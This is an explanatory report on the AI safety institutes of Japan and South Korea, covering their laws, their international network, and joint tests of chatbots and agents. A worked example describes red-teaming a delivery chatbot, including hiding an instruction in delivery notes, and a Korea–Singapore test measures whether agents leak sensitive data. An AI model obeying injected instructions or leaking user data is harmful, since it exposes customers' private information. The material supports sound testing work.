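# The AI Safety Institutes of Japan and South Korea and their place in promotion-first AI policy

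## What AI safety institutes are and how the Seoul summit led to a network of them

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) are public bodies that study and test the risks of artificial intelligence. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, with a secretariat in the government-affiliated Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research laboratory.

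Both governments follow a promotion-first policy, meaning that their main aim is to speed the development and use of AI, and they design safety measures to support that aim. Japan has since written this policy into law in the AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025, and South Korea has done so in the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Neither government gave its institute power to approve or stop an AI system. It is therefore unclear whether either institute can be a counterweight, meaning a body whose findings can delay, change or stop the use of an AI system against the wishes of those promoting it. The answer depends partly on other countries, because both institutes grew out of a series of international summits and do some of their testing with foreign partners.

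### Institutes, regulators and tests

An AI safety institute usually lacks a regulator's powers to demand documents, fine a company or order a product off the market. It measures, publishes and advises, and a ministry, developer or customer then decides whether to act. Some governments separate these roles less sharply than others. According to the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the European Commission administers the law and promotes the use of AI through one team, and Britain put its institute inside a ministry so that policy and technical decisions come from the same place. J-AISI, by comparison, works on directives from the Cabinet Office and the ministries.

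A safety evaluation is a structured test of what harm a model can do or help with, and of how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might send a chatbot several thousand harmful requests and count the refusals, or tell a model to break into a practice computer network and see how far it gets. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Because red teamers change their approach until the system fails, they find faults that nobody thought to cover in a fixed set of questions, but a fixed set gives a score that people can compare across models.

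A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. American and Chinese companies lead in building them, which leaves Japan and South Korea dependent on foreign developers. Anyone can test a model once it has been released, but an institute without legal powers needs the developer's permission to test it before then. This permission is called pre-release access.

The two institutes define "safety" somewhat differently. J-AISI's definition includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and J-AISI says its work will also "drive innovation in the use of AI". When the South Korean government opened its institute, it described a narrower field, covering risks from AI's technical limitations, from misuse and from loss of control. But the South Korean institute also had a role in promoting industry from the start. At the opening ceremony, the founding director,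 Kim Myung-joo, promised to help South Korean AI companies reduce the risks that hold back their competitiveness abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The first institutes came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including Japan, South Korea, China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern about the most capable models. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes that week. The British institute has tested frontier models since that month, according to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, and the director of South Korea's institute still talks about this head start.

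Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced a Japanese institute on 21 December 2023, after the British and American launches, and it opened on 14 February 2024 (Akinai 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). South Korea did not yet have an institute when it co-hosted the next summit with Britain on 21 and 22 May 2024.

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration at the summit on 21 May. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, expressed support for one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, and said they would strive to cooperate by "nurturing networks between these organizations". The declaration is political and not legally binding.

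The same governments attached a Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, and the network of institutes comes from their shared ambition, declared in that document, to develop an international network to advance the science of AI safety. They listed possible forms of cooperation, including exchanging information on what models can do, monitoring incidents, running joint evaluations and building shared technical resources. All of it was optional. Each government kept control of its own institute, and the institutes did not gain a right to one another's findings.

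Companies made their own promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first sixteen signatories included most of the leading American companies, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China, and Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, but no Japanese company. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out in it the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

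As written, that last promise goes further than anything the governments agreed in Seoul, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. On outside testing, the companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks. An institute in Tokyo or Seoul could cite the commitments when asking for access, but it could not enforce them.

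### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea joined before its own institute held its opening ceremony on 27 November.

The members adopted a mission statement in San Francisco and have since worked as a technical forum. They compare methods, test models together and publish what they learn. The Network has no inspectors and cannot require a developer or a member to do anything. The Japan AI Safety Institute records five meetings up to February 2026.

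| Meeting | Place | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | Launch and mission statement |
| February 2025 | Paris | First account of the joint test across languages |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Full reports on the tests of languages and of AI agents |
| December 2025 | San Diego | New name |
| February 2026 | India, alongside the AI Impact Summit | Paper on agreed and unsettled points in evaluation |

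In San Diego the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Two leading members had already dropped it from the names of their own bodies. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States' became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Japan and South Korea kept "safety" in theirs. The new name changed the Network's work less than it might suggest, because its joint work had been about how to measure models from the start. But the name does affect expectations, because a safety body might reasonably have a view on whether a model is fit for release, while a measurement body can report its results without giving one.

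The India paper, which J-AISI calls *Consensus and Challenges on AI Evaluation* in English, sets out where the members agree on testing and where they do not. They agree that evaluators should test with a clear purpose. The purpose of a test limits how its results can be used. For example, a hospital cannot use a ranking of chatbots by how often they refuse harmful requests to decide whether to let one summarise patient records. J-AISI cites the need for a clear purpose when discussing its own difficulties, and concludes that it must work with others on problems that technology alone cannot solve. In India the heads of the institutes also discussed how the Network should run in future.

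Britain now coordinates the Network. On 21 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that the institutes use it to share evaluation results and prepare common standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch their own frontier AI standards organisation, provisionally called SAFA, around the end of 2026, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*. It would work on how to test frontier models and respond to accidents. If it succeeds, the companies being tested will have considerable influence over how the tests are designed, and the public institutes will need enough expertise of their own to challenge them.

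### The joint tests

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes evaluate the same models and compare results. Differences between the teams' results are as useful as differences between the models, because a test should not yet be the basis for a rule if two competent groups run what they believe to be the same test and reach different scores.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first trial in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore's institute led the next exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. Participants from nine members, including Japan and South Korea, tested two open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

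The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards). Another AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied with the language and the type of harm. The grader's uneven reliability is a problem for institutes with few staff, which have good reason to rely on AI grading. The participants concluded that evaluators need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI grader and clearer guidance for human reviewers.

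This matters to Japan and South Korea because developers do much of their safety work in English, and a fault that appears only in Korean or Japanese will mostly harm people who speak those languages. The two institutes can offer expertise in these languages that larger partners in London and Washington cannot easily supply. The exercise could not have delayed a launch, however, because both models were already public.

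The Network's third exercise, reported in July 2025, tested agents instead of chatbots. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail, a web browser or a command line. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Japan and South Korea again took part. The teams ran tasks from public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) on both open-weight and closed models.

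They were more interested in the method than in the scores. A chatbot test ends with an answer that someone can read, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and it may fail because a tool broke or finish the task safely for the wrong reason. The evaluator has to read the whole record to find out what happened. The results are therefore not a safety ranking of the models.

J-AISI has also shown the other members its evaluation software, which it released as open source in September 2025. Its staff take part in Singapore's red-teaming challenge, and in January 2026 they brought Japanese security companies with them.

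### A first meeting between neighbours

Until autumn 2026, engineers from the two institutes had met mainly in such larger groups. J-AISI's list of international activities since November 2024 consists of Network meetings and reports, events that Japan hosted, and memoranda of cooperation with the American developers Anthropic (October 2025) and OpenAI (May 2026). The description of its international duties names the British and American institutes. J-AISI had exchanged views with South Korean officials, but the workshop of 8 and 9 October 2026 was the first technical meeting between the two institutes.

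Thirty researchers and engineers attended, according to Akinai. On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and its evaluations of models and systems, and the Japanese side presented trials of safety evaluation with industry in fields such as healthcare and robotics. On the second day, J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, its project to build Japanese benchmarks for generative AI safety and security, and the two teams discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. Korean researchers then introduced their work on multimodal red teaming, in which the attacker uses images or sound as well as text. This may have been the most useful part for J-AISI, because the detailed worked example in its own red-teaming guide covers a text-based system.

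The institutes said they aimed to lay a foundation for regular exchange of information. They signed no agreement and announced no joint project. A shared set of Japanese and Korean tests would be an obvious next step, given what the language exercise found, but neither institute has committed to one.

### South Korea as a third-country evaluator

On 23 September 2026, director Kim Myung-joo told Kim Dong-won that South Korea would volunteer if the United States and China needed a third country to carry out an assessment. The two powers were discussing AI safety before a summit between their leaders, and the United States had proposed that each notify the other of serious AI accidents. Even if China agreed, neither government would readily let the other examine its most important systems. Kim Myung-joo also thought that AI might one day have an international control regime resembling the Nuclear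 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

He called this scenario premature and, for now, a hope. He said South Korea would first need frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it. In his view Britain leads the field, and his institute has spent two years trying to catch up. In August he had told the British side that South Korea would gladly join an international evaluation system if the national institutes took part together.

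A third country would face other obstacles besides skill. The American and British institutes already test Chinese models. CAISI has measured how well Chinese systems find software vulnerabilities and write attack code, and has compared them with the best American ones. A third country would add most by testing unreleased and closed systems that a rival cannot access, but it would need the consent of both governments and the companies. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, so China might not regard it as neutral.

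Two South Korean specialists suggested other possible sources of influence. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the company ThinkforBL, argued that the country should test international standards in real industries and public services and report which ones work. He compared this with blood pressure, where doctors settled on treatment thresholds only after long clinical experience. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, cautioned that writing a document does not in itself give it authority, and that international standards need a public process and agreement. An advantage of Park's proposal is that South Korea could begin without permission from Washington or Beijing.

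### The November 2026 meeting in France

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video, to discuss the safety of advanced models. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined online. According to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026), she warned of cyberattacks and loss of control, called international cooperation essential, and said that Japan hopes to host an AI summit soon. She also asked for discussion of how to both encourage innovation and deal with risk, the position Japan takes at home.

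Accounts differ on whether Japan signed the closing declaration, but the later of two official lists, which is the better evidence, includes it. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported that Takaichi did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also omits Japan, listing Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, but the Canadian government noted that the text was still open to new endorsements. The list published a day later with Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to those six. Sakana AI, a developer based in Tokyo, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

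South Korea is on neither list, although the signatories say the company commitments from its 2024 summit helped lay the groundwork. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

The most practical part of the declaration for J-AISI is a promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for testing material. The signatories also recognise the Network's role in making evaluation results easier to compare. Developers went further than in Seoul on one point, committing to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. They still commit only loosely to outside evaluation, promising to support it where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and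 arrangements". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and it contains no common limit on risk that would oblige a company to stop. Japan's signature gives J-AISI a reason to publish more of its results, but no new right to examine a model before release.

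## The Japan AI Safety Institute: its legal setting, tasks and work

Japan's main AI law gives no public body the right to examine a model before release, and it does not mention J-AISI. The institute takes its tasks from cabinet plans and ministry directives. Its influence therefore depends on what ministers ask it to do and how companies choose to use its advice.

### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Most of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The later provisions created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all other ministers belong to.

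The Act's official English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Article 4 requires the national government to draw up and carry out measures to promote AI, and to encourage its use in government offices. Under Article 7, companies that develop, sell or use AI are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, and they must cooperate with the government's measures. Foreign companies doing AI business in Japan should expect the Act to apply to them too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

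Two articles deal with harm. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI, and the Headquarters adopted these on 19 December 2025 to encourage voluntary efforts. Under Article 16, the government studies cases where someone has infringed people's rights by using AI for a wrongful purpose or inappropriately. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". J-AISI plans to give technical support to these inquiries, and names deepfakes and copyright infringement as possible subjects.

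The Act contains no penalties, so a company that refused to help with an Article 16 inquiry would arguably breach its duty to cooperate but would not be fined under this law. The article's phrase "other necessary measures" is broad, but the article does not include a power to seize documents or stop a product. *Post Election Japan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that other laws still apply, including those on data protection, intellectual property and consumer protection. An inquiry could therefore matter most by providing evidence to a regulator with powers under those laws, which is the closest that J-AISI's planned work comes to enforcement.

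### The AI Basic Plan and its revision

Article 18 requires the cabinet to adopt a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government said it wanted to move quickly mainly because Japan lagged behind other countries in AI use and investment, and because it hoped AI could help with population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. It singled out severe labour shortages in the regions.

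The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides on AI policy, gives figures for the labour argument. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about a fifth in 30 years, or roughly 15 million people. The slides also cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by 17.2% on average, equivalent to about 12 million workers. If that estimate is even roughly right, the case for wide adoption is strong, but the case for adoption without testing is weaker, because an understaffed care home also has fewer people to notice a system's mistakes.

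Under the plan's adoption measures, ministries were to give their employees a shared generative AI platform, called Gennai, and managers were to set an example by using it. Small and medium-sized companies would get subsidies, and ministries would review regulations that hindered adoption. Some members of an expert panel wanted numerical targets for AI use and investment, but the government thought it too early to set them, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

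The government also promised looser rules on personal data, and parliament has since passed them. Organisations will be able to share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. Unlike the AI Promotion Act, the amended data law includes penalties for breaking the conditions.

In the first plan, the government promised J-AISI more staff and a system for evaluating the safety, security and "broader appropriateness" of AI models. Six months later it rewrote the plan. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, it published a draft on 19 June 2026 with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The cabinet adopted the new version on 14 July.

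The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the aim of the first and adds a principle of "trying first". By then 180,000 government employees were using Gennai. But the government also gave J-AISI more specific safety work:

- evaluating frontier models to help prevent threats to national security
- collecting information on the cyber capabilities of AI models, and evaluating them
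- gathering and sharing international reports of AI vulnerabilities and incidents
- writing safety guidelines that cover AI agents

The government's promise to connect J-AISI's evaluation results to ministries' rules, guidelines and operations may be the most important change for the institute's influence. At present a ministry can read a J-AISI report and do nothing. If the connection works, someone in the ministry would at least have to consider the result, though the plan does not say what the ministry must do if a model performs badly. The government also promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act as frontier models bring new risks. It is reviewing other rules to make AI easier to use, so the legal changes could tighten or loosen regulation.

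### Directives, partners and teams

The Cabinet Office leads a council of ministries that sets government policy on AI safety, and J-AISI's director chairs a steering committee that decides on projects, according to July slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Staff then study evaluation methods and standards, publish recommendations, and report back to the council. Companies can choose whether to follow the recommendations.

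Twelve ministries and agencies take part, from the Ministry of Defense and the National Police Agency to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries. Five research and technology organisations supply much of the expertise:

- the IPA, which hosts the secretariat
- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT)
- the National Institute of Informatics (NII)
- the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST)
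- RIKEN, a large scientific research institute

In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams, for strategy and planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and utilisation. The July slides show three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Evaluation now appears in a team's name, which fits the new plan. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

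The government wants J-AISI to be a neutral judge of AI and also to help spread it. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April paper on strengthening the institute, calls it a public third-party body that checks AI from an expert and neutral position, and defines its purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. These aims are compatible when a test shows that a product is safe or reveals a fault that the company can fix cheaply, but they conflict when the right advice is to wait. The paper gives J-AISI a role in that situation, which is to supply technical information that helps keep high-risk products off the market.

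### Guides and tools for companies

Most of J-AISI's published work consists of guidance. The table lists the main items, including guidelines that two ministries publish with J-AISI's help.

| Output | Latest release | What a company can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety | March 2025 | Deciding what to test |
| Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety | March 2025 | Planning an attack on its own system |
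| Open-source evaluation tool | September 2025 | Running tests with ready-made questions |
| AI Incident Response Approach Book | January 2026 | Limiting the damage when a system fails |
| Chief AI Officer guides | March 2026 | Putting an executive in charge of AI |
| AI Guidelines for Business | March 2026 | Setting rules for developing, supplying and using AI |

Only the evaluation guide, the red-teaming guide and the tool are mainly about testing. J-AISI built the tool because companies found it hard to turn the two guides into specific questions and data. Anyone can download and adapt its code and test questions. About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to suggest improvements.

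The other three help a company manage AI, which makes it easier to adopt. The incident book covers the whole supply chain, because a fault in a chatbot may come from the model's developer, the firm that built the application or the company that runs it. One Chief AI Officer guide is for the executive and whoever appoints them, and the other is a practical manual for the people who do the work. In the guides, getting a return on AI investment and controlling risk are parts of the same job. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry publish the business guidelines, and J-AISI helps run the study group that updates them.

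A mail-order company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries could use the parts of the testing material together. Its staff might start with privacy, which is part of J-AISI's definition of AI safety. To turn that into something specific, they could test whether one customer can get another customer's address out of the chatbot.

Next, the staff write 300 prompts. Some are ordinary questions about a parcel. In others, the sender claims to be the customer's spouse, or a courier who has lost the label. For each prompt, they write down what the chatbot should do, then load the set into the evaluation tool and run it. A red team also tries attacks that are not in the set, such as hiding an instruction in the delivery notes.

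Suppose the chatbot reveals an address in six of the 300 cases. A score of 98% would not be good enough, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. The company could retrain the chatbot to refuse more often, but it would be better to remove its access to addresses and let it report only delivery status, because an attacker cannot extract data that the system does not have. The staff would then run the tests again before deciding whether to launch.

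The company makes every decision in this example, including what counts as a pass, and could launch the faulty version without telling J-AISI. It may find its customers harder to ignore than J-AISI. Hogan Lovells expects customers, business partners and possibly government programmes to ask suppliers more often for evidence of security and risk assessment. If a buyer made a J-AISI test a condition of a contract, the supplier would have to follow that part of the guide, which the law does not require.

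J-AISI is also preparing more specialised guidance. Its business demonstration working group, which began in March 2025, includes more than 30 organisations and has subgroups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). J-AISI staff chair committees that are drafting Japanese industrial standards for AI. This work is slow, but it could eventually lead to certificates from independent assessors, which would give buyers more information than a company's account of its own tests.

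### Testing frontier models

J-AISI and Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation on 29 October 2025. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary of the main terms does not include pre-release access to models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi the same day. Takaichi thanked the company for working with J-AISI and hoped it would invest more in Japan. A government that wants a developer to invest has some reason to avoid embarrassing it with a bad test result, but it also needs to know whether the developer's products are safe.

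In December 2025 a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to turn J-AISI into a body that developers around the world would commission to test frontier models before release. It would rely on other public and private organisations at first and build its own technical capacity later.

The Cabinet Office's April paper sets out how this might happen. J-AISI would build a test environment with partners such as the IPA and NICT, then use it to find out whether frontier models could help someone cause serious harm. It would test new products from companies that had signed memoranda, and later extend the work from language models to agents and robots. The roadmap runs to fiscal year 2028 and includes tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons. "Third-party" here means neither the developer nor the customer runs the test, though J-AISI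 would still need the developer's agreement to get access.

In the same paper, officials acknowledged that J-AISI had not been able to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. Contractors including NEC had developed the tool that J-AISI released, and NII had created a dataset that J-AISI shared with other countries under its own name. J-AISI also had not checked models for backdoors (hidden ways to trigger harmful behaviour) or for attempts to steer users' opinions. The officials concluded that it had produced only guides for companies. This conclusion fits the institute's published work, but it leaves out J-AISI's part in the international joint tests, and the officials had a reason to emphasise weaknesses because they were arguing for a stronger institute.

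The paper is dated 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute found continued progress on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

J-AISI's July list of activities and deliverables contains guides, a map of AI safety activities and an annual report, but no evaluation of Mythos or any other named frontier model. J-AISI may have received results privately from Anthropic or a foreign institute. Such results could help a ministry protect its systems, but outsiders could not check them or use them to challenge a decision.

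J-AISI's visible work after April was mostly cooperation, including the memorandum with OpenAI in May and the October workshop with its South Korean counterpart. The government's broader response to Mythos focused on cyber defence. In the July plan, it promised to use frontier models to look for weaknesses in critical government systems and to warn infrastructure operators and software suppliers about the threat. J-AISI's role is to assess the models' capabilities, which takes staff and computing power.

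Some of that capacity may come from J-AISI's partners. On 14 October, NICT and two Japanese companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announced a project for a platform that continually tests generative AI with borderline questions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す* (2026). They aim to start operating it in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. The April paper already provides for J-AISI to try out new evaluation techniques from NICT, so the platform could help it move from advising companies on tests to running them.

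## The Korea AI Safety Institute: its legal setting, tasks and work

South Korea regulates AI more strictly than Japan does. The AI Basic Act places binding duties on companies, and the government can fine them for some breaches. The Act also provides for Korea AISI by name. But the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, also leads much of the effort to spread AI.

### The AI Basic Act

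The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The current text is Law No. 21311, dated 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. The original purpose clause includes both the protection of "human rights and dignity" and "strengthening national competitiveness", as translated in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the current list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 articles support AI technology and industry and ten deal with ethics and trust.

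The January amendment added measures to promote AI. Its provisions on spreading AI in the public sector were due to take effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Under a draft decree, the government would also confirm which AI products public buyers should consider first.

The law firm Cooley sorts companies' main duties by type of AI:

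- Generative AI: companies must tell users in advance that a service uses AI, and must label what it produces. Realistic artificial images, sound and video need a clear notice.
- High-impact AI: this group covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, transport and hiring. Companies must check whether their system belongs to it, explain its results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records.
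- High-performance AI: developers may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results to the ministry.

The threshold for high-performance AI is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) during training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with one trillion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

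Besides size, the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists two criteria for the duty, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on basic rights. The duty applies only to systems that meet all the criteria, according to Digital Today. A smaller model with strong hacking skills would therefore not be subject to the duty, even if it were more dangerous than a larger one.

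The science ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. It can also fine a company up to 30 million won (about US$21,000) for failing to notify users or appoint a required local representative, refusing an inspection, or disobeying a corrective order. Cooley's list of violations that can be fined does not include neglecting a risk assessment, so a developer that did this would be fined only if it then ignored an order to correct it. A large developer could easily afford the fine, so the power to suspend a service matters more.

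The ministry has set a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally defer investigations and fines, according to the International Trade Administration. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Routine fines are therefore unlikely before late January 2027.

Article 12 gives Korea AISI its legal basis. Cooley sums up the institute's task as "evaluating AI risk and developing standards". The ministry holds the powers to issue orders and fines. Even the institute's authority to test systems already in use was open to question in 2025, when the US think tank ITIF proposed adding that authority to Article 12 in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*.

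Still, the Act could give Korea AISI influence that J-AISI lacks. If the institute's tests showed that a service threatened safety, the ministry could use them as grounds for a suspension order. But the ministry would have to choose to act, possibly against a company it was also trying to help.

### The government's reasons for speed

The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the president chairs, coordinates AI policy. The council and the science ministry set out their programme in *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. They present AI as the main way to return the economy to growth and improve people's lives, and want South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

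They also argue that South Korea cannot catch up with the United States and China by following the same path, because both have far more capital and a large technical lead. They say it should instead build on its strengths in manufacturing and semiconductors and lead the world in "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, by 2030. The Japanese government gave more weight to slow adoption and a shrinking workforce.

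The plan contains 326 recommendations for ministries and agencies, 266 of them due by the end of 2026. In defence, officials want to shorten procurement drastically, because AI advances in cycles of three to six months while traditional weapons procurement takes more than ten years. Such deadlines make a safety evaluation harder to fit in, especially if a bad result would mean redesigning the system.

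The plan includes safety work but spreads it among several bodies. The National Intelligence Service is to set up red teaming and a permanent hacking test bed for the public sector by mid-2027. The science ministry is to have a system for continually checking Korean-built AI models by the end of 2026. Korea AISI will therefore need to persuade other public bodies, as well as companies, to use its results.

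### The institute's place in government

Korea AISI is part of ETRI, which comes under the science ministry. The ministry also enforces the AI Basic Act and sponsors a programme to build Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), which Korea AISI tests. This arrangement gives Korea AISI direct access to the officials who can act on its findings, but it also means that a bad test result could embarrass the ministry.

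When Korea AISI opened in November 2024, its director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", the Asia Business Daily reported. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around the institute.

Kim still took a cooperative approach two years later. He told Kim Dong-won, in an interview published as *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), that testing in South Korea should not add to companies' burdens. He wants other countries to accept Korean results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests abroad. If he succeeds, companies will have a commercial reason to ask for an evaluation, but also a reason to prefer a lenient one.

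### How an evaluation works

Korea AISI assessed models in the ministry's foundation-model programme and has tested open-source models. It also took part in assessments for Kakao, a large South Korean internet company, and for the National Assembly before they put AI to use.

Evaluators then need access to the model. They can download an open-weight model, and they can usually test a released closed model through the developer's API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. For an unreleased closed model, they need the developer to give them access before release.

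Evaluators then choose tests that suit the system. They question a chatbot in Korean as well as English, and they put an agent in a virtual environment where they can watch it carry out a task. In cybersecurity, they test whether a model can solve separate security puzzles and whether it can find a weakness, enter a system and reach a target.

Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports that the institute examines models for dangerous abilities related to national security and for autonomous behaviour by agents.

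The institute provides evidence, and the company or government decides whether to release the system or restrict some of its functions. Evaluations for customers may have the most practical influence, since a customer such as the National Assembly could decline to use a system that failed.

### What Korea AISI has tested

Korea AISI evaluated 42 South Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. The list it published in May 2026 gave little more than the models' names and the categories of tests, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. Readers could not use it to compare the models or judge the quality of the tests.

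Safety ratings and detailed scores for most of the models remained unknown. The main exception was Kakao's model Kanana. Korea AISI and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, presented the evaluation of Kanana as South Korea's first AI safety evaluation.

People in the industry told Lee that the institute may have been reluctant to reveal differences between the leading foreign models and South Korean ones, including those in the ministry's programme. This is their interpretation, and the institute may also have had to respect companies' confidentiality. If they are right, the government's wish to promote Korean models affected what the public learned about safety. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell how often an evaluation led a developer to fix a fault or delay a launch.

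### The joint test with Singapore

On 15 June 2026 Korea AISI published what was effectively its first evaluation report with detailed results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes a test that it ran with Singapore's AI safety institute to find out whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them.

Each institute designed six scenarios, including onboarding new employees, handling refunds, booking flights and writing public help pages. Both institutes then tested three large models on all 12 scenarios. Models A and B were closed, and model C was open-weight. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per model, making 360 runs per institute and 720 in total. A fourth model simulated the human user and graded the results.

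At each step, the agent reasoned about what to do, used a tool such as e-mail or a database, and read the result before continuing. The evaluators recorded every step, so they could see what data the agent had read and where it had sent that data.

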